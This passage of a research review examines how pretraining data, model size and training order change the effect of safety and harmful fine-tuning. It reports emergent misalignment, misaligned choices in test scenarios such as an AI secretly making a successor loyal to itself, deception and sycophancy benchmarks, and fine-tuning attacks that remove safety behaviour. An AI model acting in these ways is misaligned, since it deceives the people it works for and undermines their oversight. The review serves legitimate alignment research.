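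An invented association does not always work, however. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents saying that unsafe behaviour belonged only in a context marked by a made-up token. They then fine-tuned it within that context on harmful advice meant to damage its behaviour. Outside the context, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning prompts but no such documents. The benefit was not reliable in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family.

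Prior documents therefore have the most influence when the fine-tuning examples fit more than one explanation and the model has no strong association pointing the other way. Even a few examples that clearly favour one explanation can override this influence. Refusals in a safety dataset are often ambiguous, because a model could learn from them to refuse harmful requests or to refuse any request that contains alarming words. Its earlier training could then determine which it learns. Adding helpful answers to harmless requests that contain such words would rule out the second explanation and should make different models respond more alike. None of these experiments tested that prediction on refusals.

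## Models pretrained on different corpora

Midtraining adds documents to a model that has already done most of its learning. Testing the effect of the pretraining corpus itself requires training every model from scratch. This is expensive, so the models are small and most results come from one or two training runs per corpus.

### Adding toxic text to a clean corpus

Developers usually filter toxic text out of the pretraining corpus. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether this makes toxicity harder to remove later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and added posts from the forum 4chan. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each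 version twice.

Their argument concerns how a model stores concepts. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions to hold them, so some directions must overlap. If vᵢ is the direction of concept i, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Shifting the activity by α along vᵢ also shifts it by α(vᵢ · vⱼ) along vⱼ, so changing an entangled concept also changes others.

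Li and colleagues first trained tiny models to store 12 patterns in 4 dimensions. Even in the best possible arrangement, the most entangled pattern would have an entanglement score of √((12 − 4)/(11 · 4)), or 0.43. The average score in the trained models was about 0.8. Patterns rare in the training data scored higher still, but their scores fell towards the average as the researchers added examples of them. By analogy, a model trained on little toxic text should store toxicity in a direction that overlaps with those of unrelated concepts.

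To look for this in the Olmo models, researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to distinguish toxic from harmless text. They trained one for each attention head, a small unit that moves information between tokens. Average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on none, and more heads reached high accuracy. Toxicity was therefore slightly easier to detect in the model trained on 4chan data, but probe accuracy does not measure how much the direction representing toxicity overlaps with those representing other features.

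The main experiment used steering, which changes a model's activations as it generates text but not its parameters. Li and colleagues steered 30 attention heads away from toxicity at three strengths. An automatic scorer rated toxicity from 0 to 100 in the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP). The loss in the table measures how badly each model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise means steering damaged its general ability.

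| Steering | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before steering and less toxic after it at every strength. The entanglement argument also predicts fewer side effects in the 4chan model, but strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 in the clean model. It is therefore fairer to compare the models at similar losses. The 4chan model's advantage is clearest with weak steering, when it was less toxic on both ToxiGen and RTP than the clean model with medium steering and had a lower loss. With medium steering, the 4chan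 model had nearly the same loss as the clean model with strong steering, and it was far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RTP.

Toxicity after steering was lowest in the model pretrained on 10% 4chan data. It rose again with larger shares but stayed below that of the clean model. Li and colleagues did not test why. If entanglement were the only factor, toxicity should have kept falling or leveled off. The probes compared only the 0% and 25% models, so they cannot show whether the toxicity direction was clearest at 10%. Two opposing effects could explain the low point. More 4chan text may make toxicity easier to locate, with diminishing returns, but also make the base model more toxic, so that there is more toxicity to remove.

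Smaller tests with SFT and DPO are closer to ordinary safety training, although they used general instructions and preferences rather than a dataset aimed at toxicity. SFT lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.40 to 39.27 in the clean model and from 49.50 to 37.62 in the 10% model, leaving the two less than 2 points apart. DPO produced a much larger contrast, lowering the score to 38.86 in the clean model and 27.45 in the 10% model. On RTP, DPO lowered the clean model's score from 31.15 to 29.67 and the 10% model's from 46.08 to 13.02. The same preference data therefore had a far larger effect on the model pretrained with toxic data, in both points and ratios. As with steering, the lowest scores came at 10% or 15% 4chan data. Li and colleagues report no run-to-run variation for these tests, so the small SFT differences are uncertain.

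### Changing the text about AI systems

Pretraining corpora contain many stories, articles and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues asked in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) whether models learn to behave like the AI systems they read about. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and midtrained on another 50 billion. One had an unfiltered corpus. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI, using a list of terms that flagged 9% of the pretraining data. The other two had the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

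All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations, including more than 100,000 safety examples, and the same DPO. Each of the 2,671 test questions gave the model a situation and two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to itself. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last three columns differ in the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation.

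| Corpus | Base model | After SFT and DPO: no system prompt | "AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| AI text removed | 30.9 | 30.8 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 50.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |

Before SFT, the model with the good documents chose the misaligned action 35.5 points less often than the unfiltered one. After SFT, the gap was 21.7 points with no system prompt, 28.6 with the "AI assistant" prompt and 24.2 with the longest prompt, so between 61% and 81% of it remained. The 81% figure, from the "AI assistant" prompt, is the most comparable with the base models' result because their test prompts also told them they were an AI.

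The gap was almost as large on 1,503 other questions for which Tice and colleagues wrote no documents, at 33.7 points before SFT and 29.2 afterwards with the "AI assistant" prompt. The gap is therefore probably not just a result of models learning the answers from the synthetic documents, which covered the same situations as the first set of questions, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per question. The good documents lowered the average score on seven capability tests from 49% to 45%.

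With that prompt, SFT and DPO lowered the unfiltered model's rate by 3.7 points and raised the rate of the model with good documents by 3.2 points. This looks like a crossover interaction, but each change is only about one and a half to two times the uncertainty from varying the test's wording, and each corpus had only one training run. Tice and colleagues attribute the increase to a mismatch between the safety examples, which mostly concerned harmful user requests, and the test, which concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself.

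The model trained on text about bad AI behaviour throughout pretraining improved the most, by 24 points. It started as the worst of the four and finished well ahead of the unfiltered model. The corpus must therefore have changed how the model responded to later training as well as where it started. If later training only pulled all the models towards one level of safety, as in the simplest explanation of the BeaverTails and Aegis results, it would narrow the differences between them without reversing their order.

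That result depends on when the documents appeared. Tice and colleagues also trained models that saw the bad documents only in midtraining or only in a final billion tokens of training. These base models chose the misaligned action 67.2% and 73.5% of the time, respectively. After the same SFT and DPO, the rates fell to 46.8% and 47.5%, which were higher than the unfiltered model's rate. The model that saw bad documents throughout had also become less misaligned early in midtraining, although the share of such documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. That model's low final rate could be due to chance, and repeating the run would help test this.

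The effect of good documents also depended on when they were added. Adding them only in the final billion tokens cut the base model's rate to 0.9%, but the rate rose to 14.4% after SFT and DPO. Including them throughout pretraining gave a higher rate before SFT, 9.2%, but a slightly lower one after SFT and DPO, 12.4%. A base model's rate therefore doesn't reliably predict how safe the model will be after the same fine-tuning.

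### How far damage spreads after different corpora

The pretraining corpus might also affect how a model responds to later training that damages its behaviour. This is hard to study with real text because nobody can count every relevant example in it. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) instead pretrained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on an artificial language.

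Each prompt in this language is a task label followed by a sequence of symbols. Every task has two valid answers. In one task, for example, a model can give either the last item in the sequence or the first. The researchers call one answer aligned and the other misaligned, although neither is harmful. The language also has domains, which act as topics and determine which items can appear and which tend to follow which.

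Askin and colleagues varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, then used SFT to teach each model to give the aligned answer everywhere. To imitate emergent misalignment, they next ran a brief round of SFT on misaligned answers to one task in one domain and measured how much more often each model gave misaligned answers in other domains.

On the easiest task, the spread to other domains stayed between 15% and 18% whatever the pretraining corpus. On the hardest task, it roughly doubled, from about 7% to 15%, as the share of misaligned answers in the corpus rose. The effect in the domain used for the bad training grew much less, from about 35% to 41%. These two figures are inferred from the spread, which was 20% of that effect with the smallest share of misaligned answers and 37% with the largest.

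Exposure to bad examples in pretraining might therefore make later damage spread further, even if it also makes later safety training work better. The evidence comes from one very small model and a language without meaning, so it justifies testing for this effect in real models but not expecting it. Pretraining on good documents may not prevent the damage either. Tice and colleagues found that it did not protect their models against emergent misalignment.

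### Safety judgements inside the pretraining text

A developer can add comments to pretraining documents instead of changing which documents to include. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split each document into passages of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labelled each passage as safe or unsafe, and they inserted this label, which they call a safety reflection, after the passage. After unsafe passages they also inserted an end-of-text marker, so that the model would learn to stop there. They trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens prepared this way, then ran SFT on conversations with similar labels.

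The main comparison was with a model that had no reflections in either pretraining or SFT, so it mixes the effect of the corpus with the effect of different SFT data. A second comparison separates these effects by using two models that both had reflections in the SFT data, only one of which also had them in pretraining.

The model trained on reflections in both stages recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the model trained on them only in SFT. It also raised slightly more false alarms, with 94.9% of its "unsafe" verdicts correct, compared with 97.8% for the other model. It was harder to break with attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer or search for text that makes the model comply. When attackers fine-tuned the models on harmful answers, the model that had learned to reflect only in SFT soon stopped doing so, while the other continued for longer.

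The model with reflections, the one without them and a third pretrained on filtered and rewritten text all gave almost no harmful answers to direct requests. A developer who tested only such requests could wrongly conclude that the corpus made no difference.

The protection against fine-tuning also depended on two measures by the developer, who mixed about 30 of the original SFT examples into the attacker's data and made every reply begin with a reflection. Removing both measures raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave such measures out.

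### Whether bad text helps or harms

In both the 4chan experiment and *Alignment Pretraining*, bad text present throughout pretraining made the base model worse but later training more effective, so the model finished better than one without the added text. But *Alignment Pretraining* found the best results with good text. When each type made up 1% of the corpus, good documents left the rate of misaligned choices at 12.4%, compared with 26.8% for bad ones.

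Documents that show an AI behaving well may work partly in the same way as toxic text, by teaching the model what harmful behavior looks like. Many of them describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so the model also learns which option to choose. 4chan posts provide only examples of toxicity, so later training has to teach the model to prefer against it.

The results differ more on the effect of removing text. The Olmo model trained without 4chan posts ended up more toxic than those trained with them, whereas the model trained without AI text made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one, both before and after SFT. These findings may be compatible, because Li and colleagues scored the toxicity of freely written text, while Tice and colleagues recorded a choice between two described actions. The AI-text filter also removed much neutral text about AI, so the model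 may have learned little about AI systems and therefore had fewer expectations of bad AI behavior to act on. Nobody has yet run both interventions on the same models with the same tests.

*Beyond Safe Data* uses an artificial medical world to show why removing harmful text from training data can fail. The world consists of facts about which drugs cause which outcomes, and the only harmful content is text that names a drug for causing a given injury. Li, Tang and colleagues removed all such text and trained a small model on the rest. The model still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when an attacker supplied the opening words and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. It had learned, for example, that a certain drug causes heart failure, and could use that fact in reverse to name a drug for causing heart failure. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought both rates close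 to zero, but cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%. Removing only the harmful text and adding safety reflections gave rates of 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75% accuracy.

### Identical answers and random rewards

The clearest evidence that earlier training can change the effect of identical data comes from reinforcement learning on math problems. This training normally rewards correct answers, but some models improve even when the reward is random and so carries no information about which answers are right.

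In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. They collected answers from each checkpoint, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards. They repeated each combination 16 times and tested the trained models on newly generated arithmetic problems.

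| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early midtraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early midtraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The midtrained checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. It was trained on only about 0.1% more text, but the extra text came from a curated mix with more task-focused material, so the kind of text is a more likely cause than the amount. The earlier checkpoint could learn the task, since its accuracy rose by 79.5 points on average when Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers in ordinary reinforcement learning.

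The gains from random rewards varied widely, however. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where each checkpoint wrote its own answers, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 across 12 midtraining checkpoints. Only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. Starting accuracy did not determine the outcome even with correct rewards, since two checkpoints that started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

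Released models also respond differently to random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty rewards, describes an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast between the Qwen base model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been tuned. A tuned version of the Qwen model also gained little, so earlier tuning may explain part of the difference between the Qwen base model and the Llama model.

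Wu and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains on MATH-500 to contamination, meaning that its pretraining corpus contained the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. On a test released after the Qwen model, both rates were zero. On newly generated arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. Much of its apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from adapting to the chat template, because the model already scored far better without the template before this training.

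Other researchers suggest that clipping, which limits how far each update can change a model's probabilities, may strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in computer code. Another proposal is that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by the coin toss. This proposal cannot explain the difference between the OLMo-2 checkpoints, which trained on the same answers.

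Mao and colleagues propose instead that some models have abilities they do not yet use reliably, and that almost any training on the task can bring these out. In one test, they replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, but without it accuracy never exceeded 23%. They also found gains on newly generated problems, which is evidence against contamination as a complete explanation. However, Wu and colleagues found no such gains in Qwen on their own new problems. The two studies used different models and different problems, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

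## Model size and amount of pretraining

The experiments with altered corpora used small models, mostly with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Other researchers have fine-tuned much larger open models, including one with 671 billion. Much of the evidence on whether model size changes a dataset's effect comes from studies of emergent misalignment, which use harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

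Researchers can use a harmful dataset as a probe because SFT works the same way whatever the answers contain. They can train many models on identical examples and compare how much each one changes. The analogy with safety data is limited because safety data usually push a tuned model in the same direction as its earlier training, while harmful data push against it. These experiments also measure how far behaviour spreads beyond the training topic, whereas a developer of safety data first wants to know whether the model learns the intended behaviour.

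### Insecure code in models of different sizes

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, four base models and eight tuned versions, on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Each trained model completed 240 sentences, such as "When humans give me orders I disagree with, I should", and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 was the best aligned.

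The effect in the table is the score after training on secure code minus the score after training on insecure code, so it leaves out any harm that both cause. Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models with two random seeds and counted an effect as consistent if it was statistically significant with both.

| Starting model | Type | Parameters (billions) | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed | Significant misalignment |
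|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Tuned | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second only |
| Qwen3-235B | Tuned | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Tuned | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 | Neither |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Base | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second only |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Tuned | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 | Neither |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second only |
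| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Tuned | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | Neither |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Tuned | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 | Neither |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tuned | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | Neither |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 8 | 0.07 | Missing | Not with the first |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Tuned | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 | Neither |

Only two of the 12 models consistently became misaligned, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. GPT-4o also became misaligned, with an effect of 2.38. OpenAI has not published its size, so Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and effect was 0.67.

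They suggest a threshold may exist near 200 billion parameters, but the evidence for it is weak. Llama-3.1-70B's result narrowly missed significance with the first seed (p = 0.051), and its average effect of about 1.5 was larger than Qwen3-235B's 1.1. The correlation also depends on the four largest models, two of which are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. Among the nine models with up to 120 billion parameters, the published averages give a correlation of only about 0.3, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few models.

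Earlier tuning may matter as much as size, since models with the same number of parameters responded very differently to the same code. The tuned DeepSeek model had about twice the average effect of its base version. Of the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, the tuned one had almost no effect, while the base one had one of the larger effects. However, the two Llama models come from different releases, and two seeds are too few to measure such differences precisely.

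### Training past the point where the task is learned

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints saved during training. In the seven runs with significant misalignment, they found the last checkpoint before it became significant. By then the models had, on average, learned 93% of what they would learn about writing insecure code. Some misalignment may have begun earlier, since a small effect can fall short of significance.

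This timing suggests another explanation for the correlation with size. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of about 40, so most of its training came after that point. If larger models generally learn faster, training every model for the same number of steps takes the larger ones further past the point where they have learned the task. The differences between models might then shrink if researchers stopped each one at the same level of task performance.

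The learning rate also influences the size of the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein set each model's rate using rules of thumb about size, so the large and small models were trained at different rates. Using the same rate for all models would not necessarily be fairer, because a rate that suits one size may be too high or too low for another. When they cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, the model kept 97.7% of its task performance, but the effect fell from 2.38 to 0.56, a drop larger than the whole effect in most of the open models.

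Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60), even after controlling for size. But starting alignment did not predict the difference between the effects of insecure and secure code (r = −0.15). Better-aligned models therefore seem to lose more alignment from fine-tuning in general, perhaps because they have more to lose. Similarly, fine-tuning on BeaverTails made the safer models much less safe but hardly changed Mistral.

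### Small models and other harmful datasets

Small models can become misaligned when trained on other datasets. Turner and colleagues built datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice for *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and found that these misaligned models of different sizes. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained their 12 open models on reckless medical advice, all became misaligned, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Model size still correlated with the degree of misalignment, at 0.90. However, many of the test sentences concerned harm and human safety, so part of this effect is behaviour the medical data taught directly.

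Insecure code may be an unusually weak test for emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that incorrect advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance misaligned GPT-4o more than insecure code did. The format of the data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. A small model that seems unaffected by insecure code may therefore become misaligned when trained on data in a different format.

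Two models of about the same size can also behave differently after training on the same advice. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training the tuned models Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT on each of Turner and colleagues' three datasets, mixed with ordinary chat data. Of the six resulting models, only Qwen3-8B trained on financial advice was notably misaligned, in 18% of its answers. The chat data probably suppressed the effect in the other five.

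Studies of smaller models disagree about whether misalignment rises or falls with model size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Dickson in which larger models were less misaligned, with a correlation of −0.63 across models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, though this was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). They also cite Chua and colleagues, who found the opposite with medical data. Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, and Qwen3-8B no more than 9%.

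### Different behaviours behind similar scores

The widest comparison of datasets found no clear relationship with size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced a benchmark called EMERGE and used it to test eight tuned models, each trained on 13 harmful datasets. It measures eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and leaves out test prompts on the same subject as the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards, the shift is

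Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model always shows the behaviour after fine-tuning. For example, a rise from 60% to 80% is a shift of 0.5, because 20 points is half of the 40-point rise needed to reach 100%.

| Starting model | Parameters (billions) | Overall shift | Deception | Sycophancy | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
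| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | −0.1 |

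The rank correlation between model size and overall shift is about −0.1. Two Gemma 3 models of different sizes had nearly equal scores, and Qwen3-8B shifted slightly more than Qwen3-32B. But none of the models has more than 70 billion parameters, so the results do not rule out the larger effects that Schreiber and Goldstein found above 200 billion.

Domingues and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model and trained each combination of model and dataset only once. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B hardly changed in overall behaviour or coherence, so these settings may have affected them less than the other models. For Qwen3.8-27B, they point to its unusual architecture, in which the small set of added parameters they trained reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, since its average on three capability tests fell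 by 6.7 points.

Models with similar overall scores can change differently on individual behaviours. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B had nearly the same overall shift, but sycophancy rose substantially in Qwen and barely in Gemma. Domingues and colleagues also gave all 104 trained models the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used. Among pairs of models with the same misalignment rate on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Model size could therefore matter for some behaviours and not others, and a single score might not show this.

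### Predicting which answers will change

A starting model's internal activity can partly predict where misalignment will spread. Li and colleagues recorded the activity of six tuned models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, on harmful training prompts and unrelated test prompts. They averaged the activity over the training prompts and measured how far each test prompt's activity was from that average. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

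The −0.73 correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues grouped prompts into bins of up to 20 and chose the layer with the strongest correlation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) made a separate prediction for each question. The activity of Qwen2.5-32B models before the harmful training explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores after it.

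We can use these results to predict which questions a dataset will affect within a model, but not which models it will affect most. Size could matter if a larger model represents insecure code as closer to questions about deception, or further from them, than a smaller model does. The effects of safety examples could likewise spread to requests that the starting model represents as similar to the training prompts, though none of these experiments tested that.

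### Elasticity

Harmful fine-tuning often undoes safety training with far fewer examples than the safety training used. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) attributes this to the size of the pretraining corpus, and predicts that a model drifts back towards its pretraining behaviour when later training disturbs it. The paper calls this property elasticity. It includes resistance, which makes a pretrained model hard to align, and rebound, which makes a more thoroughly aligned model revert faster.

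In this argument, a language model is treated as a way of compressing text. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token that the model gives probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Training that lowers the loss therefore shortens the compressed text.

Suppose a model learns several datasets together. If dataset i has size |Dᵢ| and gives some piece of text the probability pᵢ, then the theory gives that text the probability

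p = Σ |Dᵢ| · pᵢ / Σ |Dᵢ|

Ji and colleagues derive that, as a little new data is added to a model's training, its compression of the alignment data changes faster than its compression of the much larger pretraining corpus, by a factor proportional to the ratio of the corpus's size to the alignment dataset's. If the pretraining corpus is 10,000 times as large, the alignment data are roughly 10,000 times as sensitive to the new data. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

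The derivation assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters, in which a few pieces of text are very common and most are rare. It also assumes that the datasets are independent of one another. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as the theory's main limitation. Independence is also doubtful, because unsafe answers to a set of prompts oppose the refusals in a safety dataset.

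The theorem also has a sign problem. Ji and colleagues define a normalised compression rate as a constant minus the ordinary rate, so a higher value means better compression, yet they interpret an increase as worse compression. By their formulas, a little new data would slightly improve the model's predictions of the alignment data. That is plausible for unrelated data, which would spread the model's probabilities more evenly, but it is not a loss of alignment. At most, the theorem supports the claim that a smaller dataset is more sensitive to new data. Experiments are needed to show whether the new data weakens the alignment.

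### Tests of resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning each of three Llama base models on three datasets. They then trained later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones. The later checkpoints reached a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. Because the two directions used different answers, the earlier checkpoints' answers may have been easier to predict.

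The rebound test is closer to real safety training. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but ended up less safe than the others after a small amount of unsafe training. The same reversal occurred when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

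When the experiment was repeated on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models lost their safety faster at first and more slowly later. The theorem does not predict this, because its ratio depends on the sizes of the datasets, not the size of the model. A simpler explanation is that larger models learn most things faster. In the reverse experiment, which began with negative reviews, larger models also recovered faster when trained on positive ones, which fits both explanations.

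Ji and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining by comparing checkpoints of one small model, TinyLlama, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The later checkpoints lost their safety faster at first. Because architecture and size stayed the same, this difference is easier to attribute to pretraining, but the comparison covers only one model and a limited range. Tests on film reviews with earlier checkpoints, from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens, showed the same trend.

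### Diversity, order and hidden traces

Later experiments suggest that the amount of data is only part of the explanation. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound force that depends on how varied the model's answers are. Let S be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. Among its aligned answers, let aᵢ be the share of each possible answer, and let bᵢ be the same for unaligned ones. In the simplest case, the force is

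−S · Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) · Σ bᵢ²

A negative force pulls the model away from alignment. Σ aᵢ² is 1 if the model always refuses with the same sentence and 0.1 if it has ten equally common refusals. With S at 0.9 and ten equally common unsafe answers, the force is −0.89 for the single refusal and −0.08 for the ten, so the pull is about 11 times as strong with the single refusal.

Huang and colleagues tested this with four safety datasets, ranging from one fixed template to answers in many styles. They used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B after brief general instruction tuning. Models trained on the narrower datasets ended up less safe than the others. They also lost their safety faster in later training, even when compared at the same level of safety. This fits the earlier finding that Llama 3 learned stock refusals as fixed strings that later training easily overwrote.

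In the same experiments, Huang and colleagues trained models on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until their safety scores were about as low as at the start. When they trained the models on safe answers again, those that had received more safety training in the first stage relearned faster. Two starting models with the same safety score can therefore respond differently to the same dataset because of earlier training that no longer affects the score. Elasticity does not explain this, because it describes only the pull back towards pretraining.

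The order of the pretraining data also matters. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, split one partly pretrained model into six copies and trained each on 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or text about safety. The added text was no more than 1% of the earlier pretraining, yet it changed how the copies responded to preference training after SFT. The safety text had a protective effect only when it came at the end of pretraining. Under Ji and colleagues' theory, it would have the same influence wherever it appeared.

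A fast reversal can also be partly an artefact of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the tuned model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Just 40 safe examples seemed to remove most of the misalignment, and it did not return when they trained on the risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

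### Sensitivity after more pretraining

More pretraining may make a model easier to change in general, rather than more likely to return to its original behaviour. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that models become more sensitive to changes in their parameters as they train on more tokens, so longer pretraining sometimes produces a worse model after fine-tuning.

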